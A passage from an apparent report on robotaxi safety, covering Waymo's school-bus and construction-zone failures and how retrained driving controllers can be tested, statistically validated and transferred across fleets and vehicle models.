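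In *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), the Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles still tripled in 2025, as the company put more of them on the road. The analysis is only a partial outside check, because it compares Waymo with its own past and not with human drivers.

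Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison between Waymo and human drivers. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so they would have about two in the 200 million miles that Waymo has driven without a human at the wheel. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would still have about a 14% chance of having none in that distance. The national average also includes fast rural roads where robotaxis seldom drive.

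The evidence therefore suggests that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers on the roads they mostly use, though the estimated size of the difference comes from the company's own work. This evidence does not cover every situation. The 13 entries into construction zones in spring and the 12 school-bus citations would not change the crash rate, because nobody was hit.

### Consent and the cost of delay

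Road workers and children boarding buses cannot refuse to be near a robotaxi the way a passenger can refuse to ride in one. Austin's school district acted on that concern in November 2025 by asking Waymo to stop driving at the times when buses pick up and drop off pupils. In the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo declined to suspend service because it considered its software fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The January incident happened at 7:55 on a school morning, so the requested restriction would have prevented it.

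The argument against delay starts with crash rates. If human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles and robotaxis have 82% fewer, moving a million miles of trips back to human drivers adds about 3.3 injury crashes. The people hurt in those crashes have not agreed to the delay either. The argument relies on Waymo's own claim that its technology sharply reduces injury-causing crashes, which The Straits Times reported in its article on the November recalls. Human drivers can also do badly in the situations that cause the most concern, as in Austin, where five other vehicles passed the bus.

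Some risk to bystanders is also normal. Learner drivers practise on public roads, and the public accepts this through licensing rules instead of individual consent. The comparison is imperfect because a learner's bad habit is limited to one driver, while a software fault can be present in thousands of cars. But it suggests that the authority that licenses drivers can consent on the public's behalf. California's DMV could judge the freeway operations an "imminent hazard" and stop them, while Austin's school district could only ask for operations to stop.

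A decision to restrict robotaxis in a particular situation should depend on how they compare with human drivers in that situation, not on their average crash rate. Waymo's cars could be much safer than people overall and still be more dangerous in a coned-off lane. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before it decided on the 2025 recall, but the filing includes no numbers, so outsiders cannot check that comparison.

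When a pattern of failures appears, the best response seems to be to temporarily stop the vehicles from driving in the situation that caused them. This keeps most of the safety benefit and protects the people who had no choice. Waymo did this within a day for floods and construction zones, and its refusal to do the same around Austin's school buses is hard to justify. Withdrawing the whole service would be harder to defend on the present evidence, unless the fault affected driving everywhere.

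### What only the road revealed

Each of these failures depended on a combination of physically ordinary conditions that a test designer could have staged but apparently did not stage in the right form. Once the combination is known, it is fairly easy to repeat.

| Failure on the road | What was hard to foresee | How to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Driving on beside a school bus | An old feature reacted badly to a new prediction method | Simulated buses with varied traffic around them |
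| Entering a flooded lane | The car detected the water and continued | A shallow basin for the sensors, a simulator for the decision |
| Entering a coned-off lane | Avoiding another hazard took priority | Cones and a second hazard on a closed course, then simulated variations |
| Moving off against an officer's signal | Crossing traffic hid the officer | An actor and a large vehicle on a closed course |
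| Passing a bus after asking for help | The remote agent gave a wrong answer | Recorded scenes shown to remote staff |

Repeated training on a failure works well for that failure and similar ones. The freeway incidents of October and November suggest that the training may have to cover a wide range of similar failures. Waymo's cars had a remedy for construction zones but still encountered closures on public roads that they could not handle.

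## Testing a retrained controller before release

Waymo's cars had no known tendency to drive past stopped school buses until the software release of 20 August 2025 introduced one. The miles they had already driven were therefore poor evidence of how the new software would behave near a bus. Koopman, who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, generalizes from this in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, pointing out that Waymo's cars drove most of the 100 million or more miles the company cites on other software versions.

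The best independent crash study has the same limitation, because Waymo has since replaced the software it covers. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute that American insurers fund, reported that the cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024.

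Some evidence from testing the previous version remains useful, since a retrained version usually uses the same brakes, sensors and maps, and often the same onboard safety layer. But the developer has to test the network's decisions again, because retraining may have changed any of them.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is a severe loss of earlier skills when a neural network trains on new material. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured it in two planners, which are networks that turn a list of surrounding road users into a path for the car. They retrained each planner by imitation on seven groups of recorded scenes, one group after another, as a developer might when new logs arrive. They then tested the original and final versions of each planner on the same 56 simulated scenes, each 20 seconds long.

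Before retraining, a planner called PlanTF passed 32 of the 56 scenes, meaning that it caused no collision, stayed on the road, drove in the right direction and made some progress. After all its parameters were retrained, it failed 19 of those 32 scenes and passed four that it had failed before. Its driving score, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.528 to 0.258.

The other planner, Diffusion Planner, scored 0.823 before retraining. The researchers froze its original parameters and trained only small added modules, equal to 0.61% of the network, but the score fell to 0.318. Mixing in 512 stored examples from each earlier group kept the score at 0.828. On a larger set of 630 scenes, the version trained with stored examples scored 0.820 and the original scored 0.851, so retraining probably caused a small drop that 56 scenes were too few to show.

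Scenes labelled "stationary" caused almost all of Diffusion Planner's collapse. When these scenes came earlier in the sequence, the next update largely repaired the damage. A developer who skipped tests on intermediate versions could have unknowingly released the damaged one.

The collapse may be partly due to how the planner was trained, because the researchers left out the parameter averaging it normally uses. They also retrained it on ordinary driving instead of known failures, so a developer who retrains on selected failures may see more improvement than they did.

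Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. In *MindDrive* (2025), a driving model did best after two rounds of reinforcement learning. Further rounds cut its success rate from 55.09% to 45.12%, a drop the paper attributes to forgetting. *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that retuning a whole network with reinforcement learning also made the car too cautious. The paper's method forgot 41% fewer cases.

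Networks that predict other road users' movements can also get worse on earlier scenes when they are retrained on new ones. This matters because Waymo's school-bus fault began with a new prediction method. *H2C* (2025) tested one such network as it trained on three sets of traffic scenes in turn. The network's miss rate on the first set rose from about 22% at the start to 28.5% after training on the second set and 50.4% after the third.

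### The order of a release test

A release test begins with an impact analysis, in which the developer lists what changed and which behaviours might depend on it. With conventional code, engineers can trace which functions use the part they changed. At Waymo, such a trace might have led from the new prediction method to the old feature that keeps cars from blocking buses.

To find where retraining has changed a controller's behaviour, engineers can run the old and new networks on a large sample of recorded scenes and rank the scenes by how far the two outputs differ. Tracing the retrained parameters would not narrow the search, because every decision may use them. Engineers then run extra tests on the scenes at the top of the list. For the controller that learned to wait longer for oncoming vans, these might include motorway slip roads.

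Next, the developer replays past failures, including ones that earlier releases fixed. The new version has to drive each scene itself, because comparing its planned paths with a human driver's can miss worse driving. Li and colleagues found that 6 of 12 retrained versions of PlanTF matched the human driver's paths better than the original did, but all 12 drove worse than the original in simulation.

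Both versions should drive identical scenes so that the developer can count the losses and gains. PlanTF had 19 losses and four gains. If each of these 23 changes had been equally likely to be a loss or a gain, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.26% of the time.

Average scores can hide these changes. In the main PlanTF experiments, a typical update reversed the result in more than a quarter of the scenes outside the group it trained on, while the overall pass rate in those scenes fell by at most six percentage points. Some reversals are due to chance. Two training runs that differed only in random seed disagreed on between 4 and 13 of the 56 scenes. A rule against any new failure would therefore block almost every release. A more workable rule would forbid new failures in the most dangerous scenes and have engineers examine those in other scenes.

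After the replays, the new version drives scenes left out of retraining. The developer then tests it on a closed course to check anything the simulator may have modeled incorrectly, such as braking distances or how well a camera works in low sun. Physical runs are slow, so it makes sense to choose scenes where the old and new versions behave most differently.

Finally, specialists supervise the new version on public roads. Nobody has settled how much supervised driving is enough. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) quotes a draft international specification, ISO/TS 5083. For cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over, the draft suggests about as much real-world testing as current driver-assistance systems get.

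### Why a training scene cannot also be a test

A controller that passes a school bus scene it trained on may have learned to wait for any stop arm, or only for that bus on that street. Its score on that scene is the same either way, so testers can find out which it learned only by testing it with a different bus.

To test a retrained controller, a developer has to keep whole events out of training, and preferably whole neighbourhoods. Holding back some variants of a training event is not enough. Suppose a developer creates 200 versions of one incident in Austin, trains on 180 and tests on the other 20. All 200 share the same road layout and the same bus, so passing the last 20 is weak evidence that the controller will handle a bus in Atlanta. Li and colleagues took their training and test scenes from different drives.

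Using a test set to choose between candidate versions tends to make the winner's score too high, even if none of the candidates trained on those scenes. If 20 candidates would each pass 90% of all possible scenes, and each is tested on the same 100 scenes, chance alone will typically move each score by about three percentage points. If the scores vary independently, the highest will average about 95% or 96%, and a developer who picks that candidate will overestimate it. The final test therefore needs scenes that nobody has used to choose between candidates.

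Testing should also include some kinds of driving that the retraining left out. Li and colleagues kept one group, high-speed driving, for evaluation only. Stored examples had protected Diffusion Planner's score on the groups it trained on, but at high speed the average distance between its planned path and the human's grew from 4.7 to 7.9 metres. More than half of that growth appeared after the first update, when the researchers also switched to a different set of saved parameters, so forgetting may not explain all of it.

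### What a clean record proves

Suppose a version has a true rate of p fatal events per mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If events occur at a rate of p per mile, the probability of driving n miles without one falls to 5% when pn is about 3. If n miles pass without an event, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n.

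*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates, from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no more deadly than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The American rate was almost the same in 2025, at 1.10, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*.

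In September, Waymo (2026) reported a total of 270 million autonomous miles. That is almost the required distance, but the formula assumes that the same software version drives every mile.

The result also depends on which deaths count. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) describes a crash in San Francisco in which a human driver hit a line of stopped cars at 98 mph. A person in one of those cars died, and that car bumped an empty Waymo. This crash accounts for a third of a statistical case that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than New York's ride-hail drivers. Counting one death in the formula raises the required distance from 275 million to about 435 million miles.

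Estimating a fatality rate precisely takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to record 96 deaths to measure its rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving.

### Comparing two versions

A developer usually wants to know whether the new version is worse than the old one. If both drive the same distance, the number of crashes that each needs is about

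k = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln R)²

where R is the ratio between the two crash rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The factor of 2 is there because chance affects both counts. For a 25% change, R is 1.25 and k is about 315.

In the IIHS study, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million miles. At that rate, each version would have to drive about 246 million miles to have 315 crashes, nearly as many miles as Waymo has driven in total. Detecting a doubling of the rate requires only 33 crashes, but that still takes about 26 million miles of driving.

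Supervised driving before a release can reveal only very large changes in the crash rate. Even 100,000 miles without a crash would be compatible with a true rate of 30 crashes per million miles, more than 20 times the rate in the IIHS data.

One solution is to count a more common event, such as near misses. If these occur 100 times per million miles, a developer would record 315 of them in about three million miles. However, near misses and crashes don't always change together. A version that brakes earlier and harder for pedestrians might cause more hard-braking alerts but fewer injuries, so a developer who counted only the alerts would reject a safer version.

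### Reusing the old version's miles

Conservative Bayesian inference combines evidence from road testing with what a developer already believes about the software's safety. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) first consider a single version whose developer is 90% confident, before any road testing, that it is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. Simple, well-verified backup systems might justify such confidence.

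The method then assumes the worst about the other 10%. It supposes that, if the version misses its target, its fatality rate is just above the human level, where clean miles take longest to expose the problem. After n miles without a death, the odds that the version is at least as safe as human drivers are about

θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n)

Here θ is the initial confidence, ε is the target rate and p is the human rate. With θ = 0.9, the odds start at 9 to 1, and 69 million clean miles raise them to 19 to 1, which is 95% confidence. With θ = 0.1, the odds start at 1 to 9, and reaching 95% confidence takes 476 million clean miles. Most of the reduction from 275 million miles to 69 million therefore comes from the developer's confidence before testing.

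Suppose the developer has driven those 69 million clean miles and then retrains the controller. The testing requirement for the new version depends on how confident the developer is that it is no worse than the old one.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

With 80% confidence, the new version needs more miles than the old one did. Zhao and colleagues explain that the developer had a strong belief about the old version's safety, but only a weaker belief about how the new version compares with it. Beyond a certain point, extra clean miles on the old version even make it harder to show that the new version is safe, because an exceptionally good record fits well with the possibility that the old version was close to perfect and retraining made it worse.

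The result therefore depends on the assumption that the new version is no worse, which no number of miles on the old version can establish. Past releases can't easily establish it either. By the 3/n rule, 99% confidence would require about 300 earlier releases, none of which had raised the fatality rate, and nobody can measure that rate for each release. In practice, the confidence has to come from engineers' judgement of the release tests. The calculation is still useful because it shows how much depends on that judgement. Lowering the confidence from 99% to 80% adds about 150 million miles to the driving required.

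### Making rare events common

Testing goes much faster if dangerous events happen more often. Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) describes dense reinforcement learning, a University of Michigan method that Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues published in *Nature*. A real car drives on a test track among virtual cars, and the virtual drivers learn when to make a dangerous move.

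Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the virtual drivers poorly because so few steps affect whether a crash happens, perhaps 30 of the 36,000 in an hour of driving at ten steps a second. The Michigan team removed the uneventful states and trained the drivers on the critical ones, much as Gigaflow discards uninformative steps.

Researchers tested the method on Mcity's urban track in Ann Arbor and a highway track in Ypsilanti. It reduced the miles needed for testing by a factor of 10,000. Mcity estimates that it cuts testing time and cost by a factor of 1,000.

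A crash rate measured among such drivers would be far too high, so the tester has to weight each result by how likely its traffic was in reality:

estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ cᵢ · P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

N is the number of test encounters, and cᵢ is 1 if encounter i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. P is the probability of the encounter's traffic behaviour on real roads, and Q is its probability in the test.

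For example, suppose another driver cuts in dangerously in one real encounter out of 10,000 but in half of the test encounters. Each crash after a cut-in gets a weight of 1/5,000. If 1,000 test encounters produce 100 such crashes, the estimated rate is (100 × 1/5,000) / 1,000, or one crash per 50,000 real encounters. It would take about five million encounters in ordinary traffic to produce 100 crashes.

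The weights are accurate only if the traffic model is. If drivers cut in once in 2,000 encounters rather than the assumed once in 10,000, the true crash rate is five times the estimate. Extra tests will not reveal the error, because they use the same wrong weight and only make the wrong estimate look more precise. Behaviour with zero probability in the model never appears in the test.

Comparing two versions cancels some of these errors. If both versions crash only after cut-ins, a wrong weight affects them equally and their ranking stays correct. But if the old version handles cut-ins poorly and the new one handles pedestrians who step out poorly, a model that underestimates how often pedestrians step out could rank the worse version first. Retraining often fixes one weakness and introduces another, so developers should repeat the comparison with different plausible weights.

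A search for crashes that doesn't weight scenarios by how likely they are in real traffic can find examples of crashes, but it can't estimate the crash rate. In *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning*, Cho and Behl (2020) trained a program to make Baidu's Apollo driving software fail in simulation. In one experiment, the program created fog so thick that Apollo could not read the traffic lights and stopped. In another, it caused a collision by driving the other car backwards. Both failures are worth investigating, but neither shows how often Apollo would crash on a real street.

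### The safety case after a change

One claim in a safety case might be that the car stays behind a school bus's extended stop arm. The argument would be that the car recognises the bus, decides to wait, and keeps waiting whatever a remote agent answers. The evidence would be test results for each step.

The safety case also helps with impact analysis if the developer records which software version produced each result. After retraining, engineers can find every claim that relies on the old network's results and decide which tests to repeat. The tests of the remote staff may still be valid, but the tests of the decision to wait are no longer valid.

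UL 4600 is one of three widely used documents that apply this idea to learned software. It is an American standard for autonomous products, which Koopman helped write, and it covers the whole system, including maintenance and operation. Developers have to keep the safety case up to date, so when they change the system, they must analyze the effects and provide new evidence for the claims affected. They also have to track measurements that would show a claim is false once the system is in use, such as repeated citations for passing school buses.

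ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It describes safety as a cycle that runs from requirements and data through training and testing to monitoring in use. After retraining, the developer returns to the earlier steps that the change affects.

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, covers only the machine-learning component. Its six stages are scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. New training data means redoing the work from the data stage onwards, and a new operating area may mean starting again from scoping. AMLAS also keeps the verification data away from the people who develop the model, so that they cannot tune the model to the test.

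None of the three sets a number of miles or a pass rate for a retrained controller, so the developer or a regulator has to decide how well it must perform. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes two possible rules. One, a positive risk balance, requires the system to cause fewer injuries and deaths than good human drivers. The other, known by the French abbreviation GAMAB, requires a new system to do better overall than existing or earlier ones.

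GAMAB is the more useful rule for updates because it compares the new version with the old. A release that is twice as safe as human drivers satisfies a positive risk balance, but it fails GAMAB if its predecessor was four times as safe as human drivers. Both rules concern overall risk, however, so a release could satisfy them despite more violations at school buses if it had fewer rear-end crashes.

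### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo has published more about its release decisions than most developers have. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria the company uses in these decisions. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) adds that the company does the same analysis before safety-relevant software updates, new service areas and new vehicle models.

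| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attack could succeed and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement passes its tests |
| Collision avoidance | Conflicts that other road users cause, compared with a reference such as an attentive human driver |
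| Predicted collision risk | Crash rates by severity, compared with human drivers and earlier releases |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Scores in test scenes and rates of violations |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Foreseeable scenes that could cause serious injury |
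| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, judged by their worst plausible result |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve known risks on time |
| Field safety | Monitoring on the road, with the option to suspend service |

Waymo sets a target for each criterion before the evaluation begins. The specialist in charge of each method reports on the new version, a committee of senior managers makes a recommendation, and the Safety Board decides. The board can attach conditions, such as a gradual release or limits on mileage, weather or locations.

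The predicted collision rate combines crashes and near misses from tests and earlier driving with simulations of what might have happened. Favarò and colleagues say that Waymo uses data from earlier versions only if they "remain behaviorally relevant". This restriction partly answers Koopman's objection about old miles. But they do not explain how Waymo decides whether an old version is still relevant. That decision affects how much earlier evidence counts, much like the confidence figure in the Bayesian calculation.

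Waymo also publishes no targets, arguing that industry and regulators first have to agree on what to measure. That may be a good reason not to propose a common standard, but Waymo could still disclose the targets it uses now. The August 2025 release came only about three months after Waymo published the criteria. Without the targets, outsiders can't tell whether that release passed a weak test for school buses or faced no such test.

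No criterion automatically overrides the others, although single events have blocked releases. Koopman argues for a stricter rule, under which a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in any specific situation. He believes Waymo's safety argument collapsed when its vehicles kept committing school-bus violations after two attempted fixes.

Koopman quotes Waymo's reply that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did, and that their behaviour at school buses had materially improved since the update. The first claim concerns average risk, which Koopman had not disputed. The second is relevant, but Waymo gave no figures for it.

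Koopman's own comparison is also weak. He compares 24 violations by about 200 Waymo cars in Austin, or 12 per 100 cars, with roughly 1% of human drivers. A robotaxi drives far more hours a day than a private car, so it meets more buses. A fair comparison would use violations per bus encountered, which Waymo should be able to calculate for its own cars.

Koopman also speculates that the fault was caused by a move to end-to-end machine learning, in which a single network handles most of the processing from sensor input to driving decisions. He predicts that such systems will do well in normal driving but be hard to correct in unusual cases. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, similarly told Axios that competitors' reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. Waymo's recall report mentions only a new way of predicting other road users' intentions, which neither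 confirms nor rules out Koopman's explanation.

Another criticism is that Waymo's own staff set the targets, run the tests and approve the release. Favarò and colleagues reply that certified safety experts who did not develop the release process wrote the safety case, and that a separate internal reviewer checked it for bias. Waymo also hired TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, to audit its safety case programme (Waymo, 2025). The auditors read policies, interviewed staff and confirmed that the programme followed an industry guide and an international standard, ISO 15026-2.

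This audit covered the process and did not certify a particular release. Waymo announced the audit in November 2025, the same month it installed its first school-bus fix. A faulty version can still pass through a sound process if nobody thinks of the right test.

The *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025), from the American consumer group Center for Auto Safety, includes a question on whether the service has passed a safety case audit by qualified independent auditors. To audit a retrained controller, they could run the old and new versions on a set of scenes that the developer has never seen, then examine every scene where the new version does worse than the old one.

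## Copying a controller across a fleet and to other vehicle models

A controller that has passed its release tests is a file of parameters, which a developer can copy to thousands of vehicles at almost no cost. Cars that have never encountered a school bus can then use what the controller learned from one robotaxi's encounter with a bus in Austin, but they also receive any flaw in the file.

A developer may copy a controller to identical vehicles, move it to a vehicle with different sensors, mass or brakes, or combine what many vehicles have learned into one new controller. How much of the earlier testing still applies depends on which of these the developer does.

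### Identical vehicles

When vehicles are identical, the developer copies the parameters, the software around them and the onboard safety layer. Each car still needs its own calibration because camera angles differ slightly from car to car.

If the calibration is good, nearly all the evidence from one car applies to the others. A hundred cars that each drive 1,000 miles provide 100,000 miles of evidence about a single controller. But cars of the same model often differ more than they seem to. Some have an older computer, and tyres, brakes and cooling systems wear at different rates.

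### Different mass, size or brakes

The car in the earlier braking examples needs 20.2 metres to stop from 50 km/h. A loaded delivery van that brakes at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 seconds needs about 26 metres from the same speed. If a developer copies the car's controller to the van and it commands braking 20.2 metres from a stationary lorry, as it learned to do in the car, the van hits the lorry at about 28 km/h. A shield still set for the car would not prevent this.

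In *MVAdapt*, Oh and Park (2026) measured the effect of changing vehicles in the CARLA simulator. A controller trained on one saloon car had a driving score of 80.27 out of 100 on that car. The score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions. When they copied the controller unchanged to 27 vehicle models, the average score was 19.31, and the vehicles completed less than half of their routes.

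The researchers then added a small network that uses the vehicle's size, mass, centre of mass, wheelbase, wheels, engine and gears to weight the features of the scene. They kept the part that interprets the camera and lidar data frozen. After training on about a million frames from the 27 vehicle models, the adapted controller had an average score of 78.21. On 31 vehicles it had not trained on, it averaged 63.02, compared with 28.77 for the unchanged copy. Just appending the physical properties to the network's data helped much less. In one test town, that raised the score from 25.4 to 32.1, while the full method reached 82.47.

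The adapted controller had more difficulty with a large drinks truck, scoring 30.37 at first and 61.90 after further training on about 37,000 frames from the truck. The truck completed every route both times, so the difference came from infractions. The benchmark multiplies the score by 0.6 for each collision with another vehicle, and the truck's average infraction multiplier rose from 0.30 to 0.62. Even after the extra training, the truck lost about as many points on an average route as it would for one such collision. The method also does not account for differences in brakes or steering delay.

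### Different cameras

Changing a vehicle's cameras can degrade a controller's driving as much as changing the vehicle's body. In *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors*, Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues (2026) tested planners on recorded scenes that software had redrawn as if the cameras were mounted elsewhere. The table gives the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's, followed by the share of planned paths that led to a collision. World4Drive was trained on images from one camera layout, and VR-Drive on images from many synthetic viewpoints.

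| Camera position | World4Drive | VR-Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.48 m, 0.26% | 0.60 m, 0.06% |
| Raised 1.0 m | 1.06 m, 1.29% | 0.69 m, 0.11% |
| Lowered 0.7 m | 5.01 m, 5.44% | 0.69 m, 0.14% |
| Moved 1.0 m lengthwise | 7.10 m, 6.40% | 0.72 m, 0.13% |

Hashimoto and colleagues improved World4Drive with a model that estimates depth, but its path was still off by 6.61 metres when the cameras were moved lengthwise. The software had the correct new camera positions, yet the error fell to 0.51 metres when the researchers replaced them with the old, wrong ones. The network had trained with only one set of positions, so the correct values were not in its training data. Measuring and entering the new camera positions may therefore not be enough when copying a controller to another vehicle model.

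Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, found the same problem with real cameras at Toyota. A publicly released vehicle-detection network scored 0.041 on a five-camera car, on a scale where 1 is perfect, even with the correct calibration. Redrawing the images to imitate the original cameras raised the score to 0.200, and correcting for camera height raised it to 0.207. The largest remaining problem was timing, because the network had learned from two frames a second and the new car supplied ten. Running the network's memory at the original interval raised the score to 0.420 without retraining.

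Developers can also adapt training data recorded on one vehicle for use on another. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025) describes software that redraws recordings as another vehicle's sensors would have captured them. *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (2026) proposes measures of camera layout that need only calibration data and correlate with the loss of performance when the layout changes. A developer could use these measures to estimate which new vehicle will need the most work.

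The developer can reuse the library of test scenes for a new vehicle, along with much of the evidence about maps and remote staff. It has to repeat the track tests and, using the new vehicle's properties, rerun the scenes whose results depend on what the sensors detect, how quickly the vehicle stops or how much room it needs.

### What developers report

Waymo (2026) describes its sixth-generation system as one driver for several platforms, and says it reconfigures the sensors and generalises the AI for each vehicle, such as the Ojai or the Hyundai Ioniq 5. The new system has fewer than half as many cameras as the previous one. Waymo employees rode in driverless Ojais for months before the company invited selected riders in three cities (*Same Driver, new vehicle*, 2026). Waymo also repeats its release analysis for new vehicle models, so it evidently does not rely on the old vehicle's record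 alone.

Waabi (2026) makes the strongest claim, reporting that software trained to drive a Peterbilt truck also drove a Volvo truck with different sensors and controls. The company says the software needed no new data or fine-tuning, and no human intervention from the first mile. But the announcement does not give the distance driven. If the truck drove 1,000 miles without an intervention, the true rate could still be as high as one every 333 miles. Both vehicles are also heavy trucks, so they differ less than a saloon and a drinks truck do.

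Wayve reported an eightfold improvement on a new vehicle after 100 hours of data from that vehicle (James, 2025, *Wayve's latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving*). A gain that large implies that the controller was much worse before it adapted, as in the simulated transfers. Wayve had already used one model to drive both a car and a van in 2022 (Brook-Jones, 2022, *Wayve enables autonomous driving across multiple vehicle types with single AI*). Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis have since invested in its plan for one platform across vehicles, brands and markets, according to Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, which also invested.

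NVIDIA sells carmakers a common software architecture, and each carmaker can select a subset of its features. Two brands may therefore share much of their driving software but use it for different tasks, so a clean record in one brand's cars is weaker evidence about the other's.

### Combining what many vehicles learned

The usual way to share lessons is to collect recordings centrally and retrain one controller, as Waymo does with its driving logs. In federated learning, the recordings stay where they are. *Active Client Selection in Federated Trajectory Prediction with Uncertainty-Awareness and Heterogeneous Complexity* (2026) describes the cycle for connected cars. Each car trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the new parameters to a server. The server combines them and returns the result for more training. A common way to combine them is a weighted average:

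θ_new = θ + Σ (nₖ/n) · Δθₖ

Here θ is the shared set of parameters, Δθₖ is the change produced by car k's training, nₖ is the number of examples used in that training, and n is the total number of examples across all cars.

Federated learning is better at spreading lessons that many cars have learned, such as how people drive in a region, than a lesson from one rare failure. If 4,000 cars hold equal amounts of data and only one has encountered a flooded road, the averaged update includes 1/4,000 of that car's change. A central team could take that car's recording, make hundreds of variants and give them as much weight in training as needed.

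The main advantage of federated learning is that the raw data never leaves the place where it was recorded, which matters when countries restrict exports of driving data. NVIDIA's *Federated Learning in Autonomous Vehicles Using Cross-Border Training* describes a platform that had run in production for over a year and was used by about 30 data scientists. NVIDIA used it to train more than a dozen vehicle models with data from several countries. The sites take turns training the model, and each passes the parameters to the next. This resembles the sequence of updates that made PlanTF forget earlier skills, so the developer should check whether the model still drives well in the first country after training in the last.

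*FedE2E* (Lian and López, 2026) combines controllers from several organisations after a single upload from each. Averaging the controllers can work badly here, because separately trained networks may represent the same information differently. Instead, the server runs its own driving data through every uploaded controller, aligns the networks' internal signals and trains a new controller to reproduce a weighted mixture of those signals. Signals on which the controllers agree get more weight. This could suppress a correct lesson that only one organisation has learned, so part of the weight is always shared equally.

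The resulting controller scored 55.85 in CARLA on maps not used for training, about four points more than the best earlier method. Five rounds of uploads raised the score to 60.35. With one upload, the controller succeeded on only 24.7% of the test routes, so the method is far from producing a usable driver.

The rule for combining controllers can also affect safety. *Federated Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Critic Regularization* (2026) tested several rules on a simulated highway, with five learners in different traffic. The rule that emphasised the worst outcomes and limited how much the policy could change in one update produced the fewest accidents and the highest reward.

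No vehicle has driven with the combined parameters before, so test results for the contributing controllers cannot replace a new release test. The developer also has to calibrate the combined controller for every vehicle type that will use it. Testing is harder than after central retraining because the recordings used for training stay on the cars or in another country, so the test team may be unable to replay them. Until the combined version passes, each car can drive with its frozen controller and train a second copy in the background.

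### One flaw in every car

Compare 4,000 cars that run copies of one controller with 4,000 cars that each run a separately trained one. Suppose every car in both fleets has the same chance p of failing on a given day. The expected number of failures is then Np in both fleets, where N is the number of cars. The variance, which measures how much the daily number fluctuates, can differ enormously:

variance = Np(1 − p) · [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

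The correlation ρ is 0 if the cars fail independently and 1 if they always fail together.

With N = 4,000 and p = 1/2,000, the average is two failures a day. If the cars fail independently, a day with more than ten failures almost never happens. If instead the flaw appears only after a certain kind of map update, which reaches every car overnight on one day in 2,000, the average is still two failures a day, but all 4,000 cars fail on that one day and none fail on the other 1,999.

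Cars running copies of the same controller fail together only if they meet the trigger at the same time. If the trigger is a rare street scene that each car meets at a different time, the failures stay spread out. Most real triggers probably fall between that case and one that affects every car at once. A storm affects the cars in one city, and roadworks affect the cars that pass them, like the seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area. A company that can rescue two stranded cars a day may be unable to rescue hundreds at once, and the stranded cars may block the roads its staff need.

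Copying also makes repairs much easier. When a flaw appears in one car, the developer can correct it across the whole fleet, whereas 4,000 separately trained controllers might each need their own diagnosis. To get this benefit safely, the developer has to find the flaw while few cars have it.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, often called shadow mode, the new version runs on cars in service without controlling them. It receives the same sensor data as the active version and calculates what it would do. Software records when the two versions differ by more than a set amount, and engineers check which was right. The trial tests the new version in real weather and on real sensors and computers, and its mistakes cannot hurt anyone.

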